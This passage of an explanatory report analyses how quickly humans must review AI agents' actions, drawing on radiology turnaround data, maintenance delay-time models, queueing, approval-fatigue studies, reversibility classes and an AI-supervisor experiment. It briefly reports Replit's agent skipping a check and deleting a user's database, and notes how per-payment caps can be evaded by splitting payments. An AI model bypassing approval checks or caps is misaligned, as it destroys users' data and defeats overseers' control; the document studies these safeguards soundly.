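The half-life is a simplification, because some windows for correcting an error close all at once. For example, anyone can cancel a warehouse order until it ships. The formula also assumes that reviewers are equally likely to notice urgent and slow errors, but they may notice urgent ones more often or less often. A large bleed is easier to see than a small one, but a small perforation can be urgent and hard to see.

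### When a slower reviewer does better

The formula can help decide whether an attending should review at night or a specialist should review in the morning. Suppose the specialist catches 90% of the errors after nine hours. To prevent as much harm, an immediate reviewer would need to catch about 69% if the half-life is 24 hours, or 87% if it is a week. With the one-week half-life, a small loss of accuracy could therefore cancel the benefit of reviewing sooner.

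Reviewers can miss a dangerous action even when they check it immediately. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's programming agent and approved or refused its commands. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

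With a detection rate of 13.6%, 86 of 100 errors would end in harm even with no delay. If the window had a 24-hour half-life, a reviewer who caught 80% the next morning would do far better, and could wait about 61 hours before losing the advantage. With a one-hour half-life, the advantage would be gone in a little over two and a half hours.

The testers may have been less careful than developers protecting their own work, because they were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs. But Anthropic also reports that real users approve 97% of permission prompts, most of which are probably for harmless commands. Users reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents, so they do seem to pay attention when the decision is substantial.

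An automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and that rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the check may do worse on subtle errors because these commands were obviously dangerous. But if an automated check can immediately stop most errors that do harm quickly, a person can spend more time on the rest.

### Checks at fixed times

So far we have assumed that every error waits equally long for review, but when reviews are scheduled, the wait depends on when the error occurs. If a developer reads the log at nine every morning, an error from 8 a.m. waits one hour and an error from 10 a.m. waits 23. Maintenance engineers have the same problem with machines they inspect on a schedule. A worn part gives off heat or noise for a while before it breaks, and an inspection during that time can prevent the failure.

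Christer and Waller (1984), in *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems*, applied delay-time analysis to this problem in factories. The delay time, h, is the time from when an inspector could first have noticed a fault to when it becomes a failure. It corresponds to the recovery window, not the reviewer's delay.

Suppose inspections come every T hours and a fault is equally likely to appear at any point between them. A fault with delay time h becomes a failure before the next inspection only if it appears in the first T − h hours of the interval. The chance of that is (T − h)/T, or zero if h is longer than T. If f(h) describes how common each delay time is, the share of faults that become failures is the average of these chances:

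Share of faults that become failures = ∫₀ᵀ ((T − h)/T) f(h) dh

With a daily check and a 24-hour half-life, 28% of the windows close before the review. If every error waited the full 24 hours, 50% would close. With a daily check, the share rises to 94% for a half-life of one hour and falls to 5% for a half-life of one week.

These percentages assume that the inspector notices every fault. Wang, in *Delay Time Modelling*, reports that this assumption failed in almost all the real cases engineers studied. In Wang's version of the model, an inspector notices each fault with a fixed probability, and a missed fault is still there at the next inspection.

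That second chance is valuable when windows are long. Suppose each daily check catches 80% of the errors present and the half-life is a week. Compared with checking each error once, rechecking the same work every day reduces the share of errors that end in harm from 24% to 7%. With a 24-hour half-life, it reduces the share only from 42% to 36%. The real gain would be smaller because reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

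#### A hospital that checked its pumps too rarely

Wang gives an example from an English teaching hospital, which kept repair records for 105 volumetric infusion pumps and 35 peristaltic pumps. The hospital inspected them every six months. Its staff estimated that inspecting a volumetric pump cost £15, repairing a fault found at inspection cost £50, and a failure cost £2,000. They estimated that a peristaltic pump failure cost £1,000.

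In the model, the cheapest interval between inspections was about 30 days for the volumetric pumps and 70 days for the peristaltic ones. The fitted delay times had half-lives of about 40 and 75 days, respectively. If faults appeared evenly over time, about 70% of volumetric pump faults would become failures between six-monthly inspections, compared with about 22% if inspections took place every 30 days.

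A good interval therefore depends on the window, the cost of checking and the cost of failure. The cost of failure was the hardest to estimate because a pump can fail while a patient needs it. Wang warns that a different estimate would have changed the recommendation. A company that sets a review schedule for an AI agent will also find the cost of failure hard to estimate.

### Errors that repeat while they wait

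An agent that keeps working until someone stops it makes more errors the longer the review takes. If it takes 1,000 actions an hour and 1% of them are wrong, it makes 90 errors in nine hours.

If those errors have the same cause, the reviewer may need to notice only one of them to stop the agent and find the rest, but a reviewer who doesn't recognise this kind of error could miss all 90. With a 24-hour half-life, about 11 of the 90 windows would have closed by the time of the review. Halving the delay to four and a half hours would cut the harm to roughly a quarter, with only about three windows closed, because there would be half as many errors and each would have waited half as long on average.

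Many companies won't have time to check every action, so they may check a random sample. If 1% of actions are wrong, and a reviewer checks 5% of actions and catches 80% of the errors among them, the chance that an action leads to a caught error is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.8, or 1 in 2,500. The reviewer therefore catches the first error after 2,500 actions on average, by which time the agent has made about 25 errors. The reviewer has a 37% chance of catching no errors in the first 2,500 actions and a 14% chance of catching none in the first 5,000.

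At 1,000 actions an hour, an agent completes 2,500 in two and a half hours. A radiology department that reads 47 scans a night would take 53 nights to read that many. If only 0.1% of actions were wrong, it would take 25,000 actions on average to discover the first error. The agent would still have made about 25 errors by then, because the number of errors made before the first discovery depends only on the sample size and the detection rate.

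Reviewing a sample of actions gives very little protection in individual cases. If reviewers check 5% of actions and notice 80% of the errors in them, they catch 4% of all errors, however fast they work. Utah's plan to check 5–10% of later prescription renewals could reveal a recurring fault, but it would rarely help a patient who had received a wrong renewal.

### How queues lengthen the delay

A reviewer who takes 36 seconds per case can handle 100 an hour, but cases will often wait much longer than 36 seconds. If cases arrive at random and take random times to check, the average time from arrival to completed review is one hour divided by the reviewer's spare capacity, which is the number of cases they can handle in an hour minus the number that arrive. That average is 6 minutes at 90 arrivals an hour and 12 minutes at 95. At 99 it is an hour, ten times as long as at 90, though the reviewer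 has only 10% more work.

At 100 arrivals an hour or more, the queue keeps growing. The waiting times are long-run averages, and a queue this close to capacity takes weeks to reach them. If a reviewer started a nine-hour shift with no backlog, cases would usually wait less than an hour. But a backlog that carries over from one day to the next can build up without any single day seeming unusually bad.

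*Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check AI output, and finds that AI can reduce the average human time per task while increasing the average wait. This can happen when a few tasks take much longer than the rest. Suppose ten tasks arrive at random each hour, and one person does each in exactly five minutes. The average wait before starting a task is 12.5 minutes. Now suppose AI reduces 95% of the tasks to a two-minute check, but the other 5% need 50 minutes of repair. The average time per task falls to 4.4 minutes, but the average wait rises to about 40 minutes because other tasks queue behind the repairs.

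Overnight scans form a queue for review. If one consultant took five minutes over each of 47 scans, the last would be read almost four hours after the first. A patient whose scan had already waited nine hours could wait almost 13 hours in total, so scans with short recovery windows should be read first.

#### Detection also takes time

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time a proper review of each one takes, and C is the reviewers' available time. If an agent takes 2,000 actions overnight and each needs two minutes, a full review takes about 67 hours. One person with eight hours can do 12% of it. Skipping the rest or hurrying through everything lowers the detection rate.

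An experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, suggests roughly how much less a reviewer catches when hurrying. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. Some requests looked harmless but broke the user's rules because of something the agent had done earlier. In one scenario, the user had approved an auditor as a recipient, but only for summary totals. The agent copied raw invoice rows into a file and then asked to send that file to the auditor.

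Each volunteer used one of four screens. The simplest showed a short description of the next step. Another added the exact details of the command, and a third also included the user's original rules and a full log in time order. The last screen showed the same facts as the log but linked the relevant earlier steps and stated their combined effect.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests caught | Median time per decision | Decisions per hour at that pace |
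|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 16 seconds | 221 |
| Exact command | 57% | 23 seconds | 154 |
| Rules and full log | 68% | 39 seconds | 93 |
| Rules and linked summary | 76% | 33 seconds | 108 |

At 100 requests an hour, a reviewer using the linked summary could just keep up and would catch 76% of the unsafe requests, compared with 45% using the short description. At 200 an hour, the same reviewer could check only about half the requests and would catch about 41% of all the unsafe ones, slightly fewer than by reading the short description of every request. To benefit from the linked summary at that rate, the company would have to hire another reviewer or slow the agent.

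The linked summary's advantage over the full log could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Detection rates in real use would probably be lower for all four screens, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe and each person made only 12 decisions. These conditions may explain why even the people who saw the short description did much better than Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones.

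Tired reviewers could make full review worse than partial review. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who became less reliable with each extra case, at a rate Turan assumed. Less danger got through when the reviewer saw about two thirds of the actions than when the reviewer saw all of them. Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the agent's actions were approved automatically.

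An agent's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. This may be because one system gave better signals about which outputs to check.

### Deadlines in use

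Hospitals set deadlines for reports, but these vary widely and some don't cover the final report. In 2011, the Toronto hospitals that Friedman and colleagues studied, along with affiliated teaching hospitals, aimed to finish 90% of reports within four hours during the day and six hours overnight. To help meet these targets, the hospitals kept staff radiologists on site outside normal hours. Friedman and colleagues measure the overnight results against nine hours instead of six and don't explain why.

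| Scans reported within the limit | Before August 2011 | August 2011 to spring 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| CT by day (4 hours) | 17% | 76% |
| CT overnight (9 hours) | 55% | 89% |
| Ultrasound by day (4 hours) | 2% | 68% |
| Ultrasound overnight (9 hours) | 25% | 79% |

These are large improvements, but none of the four groups reached 90%, even with the looser overnight limit.

NHS England's *Diagnostic imaging reporting turnaround times* (2023) allows four hours to report CT and MRI scans of emergency patients and acutely unwell inpatients. The limit is 12 hours for other urgent inpatients, 24 hours for non-urgent inpatients and up to 28 days for routine outpatients. A trainee's preliminary report can satisfy the four-hour limit, which gives the emergency doctor an early answer, but the guidance sets no separate deadline for a consultant to check that report. Only the 28-day maximum explicitly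 covers every verified report.

Smyth (2025), a British health minister, confirmed in a parliamentary answer that hospitals must still meet the four-week limit. More than 170,000 emergency scans in 2023 waited over 28 days for a report, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR response to NHSE data release on diagnostic imaging times*. When the guidance began, the national data recorded reporting times only in whole days, so NHS England couldn't use them to check whether hospitals were meeting the four-hour limit.

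American trauma centres have a stricter rule for the final reading. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) requires a final interpretation of every CT scan within 12 hours of the scan. The final report must also record any changes from the preliminary one and what the radiologists told the trauma team. The American College of Radiology wants treating doctors to hear of significant changes "as soon as possible", but does not set a limit in hours.

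A report then has to reach someone who acts on it. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Management of Investigation Results in the Emergency Department* (2023) calls for immediate review of time-critical results and allows 72 hours for non-urgent ones. It says an X-ray report may arrive within 10 minutes or after 10 days. The college estimates, from anecdotal experience, that reviewing results takes about four hours of work a day in a medium-sized department. A hospital that doesn't set aside those hours could meet its reporting target and still leave corrections unread.

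The next table compares some of these limits with three illustrative recovery windows.

| Limit | 1-hour half-life | 24-hour half-life | 1-week half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto, daytime report: 4 hours | 6% | 89% | 98% |
| Toronto, overnight report: 6 hours | 2% | 84% | 98% |
| American trauma centres, final CT report: 12 hours | Under 1% | 71% | 95% |
| British emergency departments, non-urgent results: 72 hours | Under 1% | 13% | 74% |
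| England, any verified report: 28 days | Under 1% | Under 1% | 6% |

(Share of recovery windows still open at the deadline.)

A 12-hour limit is very good for errors that take a week to do harm, acceptable for some that take a day, and useless for those that take an hour. The real figures would be somewhat worse, because the reporting limits cover only the time until the report is ready, not the time it takes to contact the patient.

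### Limits on reviewers' workload

Proposals for AI agents focus on how much work a reviewer can handle rather than how many hours review can wait. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a maximum sustainable workload for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. If the work exceeds the limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

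This rule is sensible because it keeps the queue from growing indefinitely. Hospitals can't use it as easily because they can't control how fast injured people arrive. But Reid and colleagues give no figure for a sustainable workload. The fastest paces in Hossain's experiment come from sessions of about 20 minutes, so we shouldn't expect reviewers to sustain them all day.

To find the limit, Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the reviewers' work and comparing how many they catch under a normal workload with how many careful reviewers catch with plenty of time. They also suggest tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often reviewers overrule the agent. If the detection rate drops as the workload rises, the company has found its limit, even if the queue is still short.

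*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of deployed agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Ten steps may take an agent only seconds, and a step limit has no fixed relation to the recovery window, since an agent can delete a database in one step or spend a hundred steps writing drafts that a person can discard.

### Deriving a deadline from the recovery window

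Each kind of action should have a review deadline based on its recovery window. If a company is willing to lose one in ten of the corrections that a prompt review would have made in time, it has to make the correction within about 15% of the half-life. This allows 9 minutes for a one-hour half-life, a little under 4 hours for a 24-hour half-life and about a day for a one-week half-life. More serious harm would justify a stricter standard.

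The half-life is a poor guide when some windows are much shorter than the average. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a paper on security incidents at AI companies, recommends comparing the shortest observed time to harm with the time needed to raise an alert and stop the agent. The test should use a realistic workload, with several agents running at once. This comparison is safer for severe harms, though the shortest observed time may not be the shortest possible.

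Even radiology, which has decades of data on errors, has no good estimate of these windows. One physician estimated that 19 of the 28 corrections in Toronto could have waited 24 hours. If the windows for the other nine had closed by then, the half-life would be about 43 hours. With only 28 cases, the half-life could be anywhere from about one to four days, so a delay of between 3 and 15 hours would be enough to lose one in ten corrections.

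That calculation also assumes that the windows close at a steady rate. The Toronto figures would fit all nine closing within the first hour, in which case a six-hour target would have saved none of them, or all nine closing after 20 hours, in which case a nine-hour wait would have done no harm.

The larger Seoul study doesn't settle how long review can wait. About 6% of recalled patients had an adverse outcome after a typical wait of nine hours, which would imply a half-life of about four days. For digestive disease it would be about two days, which is plausible. But the same method gives about five days for tumours, and missed tumours surely don't become untreatable that fast. Nearly all the adverse outcomes were delayed operations, which don't show that it had become too late for treatment to work. The English X-ray trial had too few missed injuries to measure a half-life.

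Maintenance engineers have asked technicians to estimate how long a fault is noticeable before it causes a failure. When a machine fails, the technician estimates how long ago an inspector could first have noticed the fault. When an inspection finds a fault in time, the technician also estimates how much longer the repair could have waited. Hospitals could ask the doctor who receives each correction a similar question, and a year of answers would probably be more informative than the 28 Toronto cases. The answers would still be rough, since Wang reports that even experienced technicians found these times extremely difficult to estimate.

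For some actions by AI agents, a company could measure the window for review from its own records. A mail system may log when the recipient opened a message, and a warehouse records when an order left. If half of all misdirected messages have been opened within 20 minutes, a reviewer who reads the log the next morning is too late for at least half of them. Other harms leave no timestamp, as when a manager bases a decision on a wrong figure weeks after reading it in a report.

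## Which actions must wait for review or stay undoable

A company that can't measure a recovery window can limit the harm in two other ways. It can hold an action until someone has reviewed it, or make sure that someone can undo it afterwards. Both have drawbacks, so the company has to decide which actions justify them.

Economists worked out the case for waiting in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, compared developing a wilderness now with leaving it alone while people learn what it is worth. People who leave a valley wild this year can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but once they flood it they can't bring it back. Leaving it wild has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher and to Henry, who published a similar argument the same year. The idea applies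 when the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible and waiting will bring new information.

A morning review can provide that information. Suppose an AI agent books flights overnight and gets 5% of bookings wrong. The right ticket is worth £100 to the company, while a wrong one costs it £900. A person who checks in the morning would catch 80% of the errors, but waiting until then raises the fare by an average of £10.

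| What the agent does | Average value per ticket |
|---|---|
| Buys a non-refundable ticket now | £50 |
| Waits for the review, when waiting costs £10 | £76 |
| Waits for the review, when waiting costs £60 | £26 |
| Buys a refundable ticket now, with a £20 cancellation fee | £85 |

The review prevents a £900 loss on 4% of tickets, an average saving of £36 a ticket. Waiting is worthwhile if it costs less than that, as it does here. But if the passenger is stranded at an airport and a night's delay costs £60, the agent should buy the ticket now, even though one in twenty tickets will be wrong.

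Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning while an option stays open from the net value of waiting. The value of learning is £36 for both passengers. The net value of waiting is £26 for the ordinary passenger and minus £24 for the stranded one.

The refundable ticket is better than either choice, because the agent can act at once and cancelling cuts the cost of most £900 errors to £20. Being able to undo an action is worth most when delay does harm. The company should therefore be willing to pay up to £35 extra for a refundable fare for the stranded passenger, but only about £9 for the ordinary passenger, for whom waiting is a good alternative.

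### Four classes of action

A reversible action, such as changing a label, can be undone. A compensable action can't be undone, but its effects can be made up for, as when a shop refunds a customer it overcharged. An irreversible action can't be undone or compensated for. A pausable action is one that an agent has started but that hasn't taken effect yet, such as an email waiting in an outbox. An action's class can change over time, since the same email becomes irreversible once someone reads it.

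*Revisable by Design* (2026) has a similar classification, which it traces to database research from 1987. It assumes developers can know the mix of classes in a task before it starts, from the tools the agent will use, which is probably too optimistic. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

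The command alone is a poor guide to an action's class. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. Developers have to judge an action by its consequences.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for fully restoring an earlier state. A complete record of that state must exist, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed version. If an agent overwrites a private file, a backup can meet all three conditions. If the agent also emails the file to a stranger, restoring the original does not recall the emailed copy.

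They sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes and suggested a default permission for each:

| Class | Tools | Default permission |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 333 | Act freely |
| Restorable | 31 | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | 18 | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | 39 | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | 115 | Never act without authorisation |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are irreversible and only 15% are restorable. These are draft judgements made with AI help and may be too lenient. When Sufi reviewed a sample that included all 31 restorable tools, again with AI suggestions, he put only two tools in that class. The figures also don't account for how often agents use each tool, so most of what an agent does overnight could still be undoable.

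Hospital decisions also differ in how easily they can be undone. Keeping a patient overnight for observation postpones the decision to discharge but takes up a bed. Confirming a patient's phone number before sending them home makes the discharge partly reversible, because the hospital can call them back but can't restore the lost hours of treatment. Surgery is irreversible, so a doubtful scan is a good reason to wake a senior radiologist before operating. But if the patient has a perforated bowel, waiting until morning for a review may be more dangerous than operating without one.

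### GoEX and the case for acting first

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *GoEX* for letting agents act before a person checks their work. They argue that people find it hard to tell what code will do by reading it, but much easier to judge the result. They call checking the result "post-facto validation" and compare it to tasting a cake instead of reading the recipe. They concede that checking the process may be better for some work, such as an audit report.

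Patil and colleagues' design has two protections, an undo for actions that can be reversed and "damage confinement" for the rest. Before an agent acts, the system looks up the reverse action in a table. If the table has no entry, a language model writes one, and the system records whether the reversal worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as letting the model be wrong at most once. One failure may be tolerable for a chat message but not for a bank transfer, so developers can also fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to actions they know how to reverse.

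*GoEX* describes a design in which the system can first try an action and its undo on a separate copy of the files or database. Copying a whole database takes a lot of computing resources, so the model creates a miniature version for the test. An undo could therefore pass the test and still fail on the real data. The paper doesn't measure how often the undo actions work.

Two years later, such protections still seemed uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that undoing outside effects, such as payments, is rarer still. In *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly described how the software controls an agent's use of tools, but only six made clear where it stops for a check, and only two explained recovery. Companies may have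 protections they don't describe in public, but the gap is still striking because Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose detailed documents.

### Ways to hold an action back

With a draft or staged change, the agent prepares the work and a person releases it. This prevents harm overnight, but the work stays unfinished and can go out of date while it waits. One system described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* rejects stale proposals at release. *GoEX* can stage database changes by leaving a transaction open until the user accepts or cancels it. This guarantees a clean undo, but a transaction left open until morning could block other users' work all night. *GoEX* also suggests that outside services offer a "dry run", which shows what an action would do without carrying it out.

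Delayed sending holds a message for a set time, then sends it unless someone has stopped it. This suits messages that matter enough to check but shouldn't wait indefinitely. The hold has to last longer than the review delay. A one-minute hold lets a user stop an email if they notice the mistake at once, but not if they read the log at nine the next morning.

Caps limit how much an agent can spend, how many actions it can take or what it can reach. Patil and colleagues give the example of a user who would risk a pizza going to the wrong address but wouldn't give an agent access to their bank account. Caps need no reviewer, but they stop legitimate work once the agent reaches the limit. An agent can also get around a per-payment limit by splitting a large payment into several small ones, and a spending limit doesn't prevent a damaging email. Their system, *GoEX*, unlocks an account when the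 service's name appears in the user's request, so a request not to use the bank could presumably unlock the bank account.

### Ways to put things right afterwards

A snapshot saves the earlier state so that someone can restore it. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on files that an agent had edited. Restoring the whole file worked in all four tests where nobody had edited it since, but it erased the later edits in all eight tests where somebody had.

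A more careful method removed only the agent's change. It preserved the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when both edits were on the same line. These were small, artificial tests, but in general, the later the review, the more other people will have built on the agent's work and the harder it is to undo.

Restoring the agent can cause a different error. If the system returns an agent to a point before it made a payment, the agent may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes ACRFence, a prototype that records irreversible effects and checks the record after a restoration. ACRFence works only for effects that someone has identified as irreversible. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent and its working environment together, and lets the agent keep what it learned from the failed attempt.

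Restoring a snapshot can't undo effects on other people's systems, so developers use compensating transactions for those effects. Each step in a long task has a planned counter-step, such as cancelling a booking, and if the task fails, the system runs the counter-steps in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps before a person approves the action, so the reviewer can inspect them. But it checks them against the current state and doesn't fully simulate the state after the action.

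Compensation costs money and can fail. A shop can ask a customer to return a mistaken refund, but the customer may have spent it. Compensation can also cause new damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row to it, so removing the table also deleted that person's row.

### An AI supervisor before irreversible steps

If nobody can undo an action or limit its harm to an acceptable level, someone should approve it first. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a check made after a payment or message is sent "records consent too late". The agent also shouldn't be able to skip the check, as Replit's agent did when it deleted Lemkin's database. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) puts approval points in the application's specification, and the surrounding software enforces them whatever the agent decides.

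Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested whether another AI model could check an agent's actions before they happened. Agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, on tasks such as compensating customers for late deliveries. A supervisor model saw each refund, cancellation, email and stock change, as well as the agent's final statement that the task was complete. It could let the action go ahead or, once per run, replace it with a different one, but it could not send the agent instructions.

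Each supervisor saw 87 recorded runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success, without knowing which were which. To measure the effect of an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the shop to the moment before the action, substituted the supervisor's choice and ran the agent from that point five times. They then did the same with the agent's original action, so that the supervisor got no credit for recoveries that would have happened anyway. The net score deducts five points for each intervention.

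| Supervisor | Gain in success on failing runs (points) | Interventions in the 25 successful runs | Net score, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 2 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 3 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 1 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 8 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 3 | 18.1 |

The best supervisor rescued a large share of the failing runs, but about half still failed. The supervisors intervened in 17 of the 125 cases where they should have left a successful run alone. These interventions did no harm on average, because the agents nearly always completed the task anyway. Success on those runs rose by an average of 0 to 0.8 points. But a single intervention can do damage. In a separate test, where models proposed corrections to runs that had already failed, one correction cut the agent's success from three continuations in five to none.

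Unnecessary interventions would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where most runs succeed. If 20 of 1,000 runs would fail, a supervisor with Gemini's rates would intervene in about 19 of them and in about 78 of the 980 good runs, so four in five interventions would be unnecessary. The test included only 25 successful runs, so the true rate at which Gemini intervenes in good runs could be anywhere from about 1% to 26%.

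The experiment also suggests that a model that reviews finished runs well may still supervise live runs poorly. When GPT-6.1 Sol examined the same failed runs afterwards, knowing that they had failed, its corrections gained 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 when it intervened live. During live runs, it tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference.

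### When approval requests pile up

Runs in *ReplayRCA* averaged 17 of these checkpoints. If an agent ran 100 such tasks a night and one person had to approve every checkpoint, that person would face 1,700 requests a night. They would soon develop approval fatigue, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done. Shi and DiFranzo would therefore have the agent ask for approval only when an action is consequential and hard to reverse, when the agent is very uncertain, or when the action affects people other than the user.

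That advice is sensible, but choosing the right actions is hard. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to 2,158 recorded agent runs, some of which contained an attacker's instructions. They counted how often each rule would have required approval in the 1,209 harmless runs, and checked whether it would have stopped the harmful action in 29 successful attacks.

| When the rule asks | Requests in harmless runs | Harmful actions stopped, out of 29 |
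|---|---|---|
| Only before severe actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Before anything that makes a change | 1,895 | 18 |
| By reversibility class, with a check for data leaving | 1,904 | 29 |

Requiring approval only for severe actions cut the number of requests by about 43% compared with the third rule, but let 20 of the 29 attacks through. The third rule stopped all 29 and produced only about 1.6 approval requests per harmless run. It did better than the second rule only because it treated website visits as possible leaks. An agent can pass on private data in the web address it requests, so a company that wants few approval requests can't safely exempt every action that looks like reading.

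The test used recordings of one older model, and nobody had to answer the requests, so it can't show how carefully people would have read them. It does suggest that file backups alone won't reduce the requests much. When Waghmare and Sufi assumed that the system saved private files before an agent added to them, the number of requests in harmless runs fell by only one.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

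According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, and override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to "a safe state".

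Under these requirements, review has no deadline and actions don't all have to be reversible. Article 14(5), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It generally forbids anyone to act on such an identification until at least two people have separately confirmed it.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028, as the trade association Leaseurope reports.

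Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 will work well for agents. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. An automatic shutdown works only if someone foresaw what should trigger it. They also find a gap in responsibility, because the provider must design oversight measures but the Act doesn't clearly oblige the company using the system to implement them. Their criticism of stop buttons is strongest for single actions, since a stop button can still prevent an agent from repeating an error hundreds of times.

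Many agents will fall outside Article 14. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies a customer service agent that processes refunds as subject to the Act's transparency rules, and as high-risk only if it is part of decisions about credit or insurance. A shop that runs such an agent overnight will therefore usually have to set its own limits.

### An agent that handles refunds overnight

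Suppose an online shop receives 100 refund requests a night, and a member of staff reviews the agent's work at 9 a.m. The shop could set limits like these, though the amounts are only illustrative:

| Action | Class | Recovery window | Permission before review | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order and the refund policy | No effect | Not needed | Yes | Only the records of the customer who wrote in |
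| Add a note to the order | Reversible | Until a colleague relies on it | Yes | None |
| Give store credit | Reversible | Until the customer spends it | Yes | £50 per customer |
| Refund the original card, up to £50 | Compensable | Until the customer spends the money | Yes | £50 per customer and £2,000 a night |
| Refund more than £50 | Pausable | Until staff release it | Draft only | Not needed |
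| Cancel an unshipped order | Reversible | Until another customer buys the item | Hold the parcel only | 20 parcels a night |
| Email the customer | Pausable, then irreversible | Until the email leaves the outbox | Standard wording for small refunds, otherwise draft only | One per request |
| Refund a different bank account | Irreversible in practice | Very short | No | None allowed |
| Delete an account or send customer data outside the company | Irreversible | None | No | None allowed |

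If 80 of the requests are for small refunds averaging £20, the agent pays out £1,600 before anyone checks. If 2% of those refunds are wrong, the shop loses about £32 a night, even if no customer returns any money. That is probably less than it would cost to have someone approve refunds overnight.

The nightly cap limits losses from errors with a common cause. If the agent reads an outdated refund policy, one of the traps in *ReplayRCA*, it could get all 80 refunds wrong and lose the shop £1,600. On a busier night, the cap would limit the loss to £2,000. The limit per customer stops the agent from paying a £200 claim in four parts, whether by mistake or because a customer persuaded it to.

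The other 20 refunds wait until morning. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each can read them all properly in 40 minutes. The emails about them have to wait too. If the agent told a customer that £200 was on its way and the reviewer then rejected the refund, the shop would have to pay anyway or break its promise.

A few customers can't wait for review. If the shop charges someone £800 by mistake, they may be unable to pay their rent, and the delay would harm them more than a wrong refund would harm the shop. The agent should be able to pass such cases to on-call staff, and the shop should count these cases, because a large number would mean waking someone every night.

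Cancellations need a different solution because the warehouse can ship an order before the review. If packing starts at 6 a.m., an order whose cancellation waits for a 9 a.m. review will already have left. If the agent cancels the order at once, another customer may buy the last item before anyone notices a mistake. Holding the parcel until the review avoids both problems, though an order the customer still wanted will arrive a day late.
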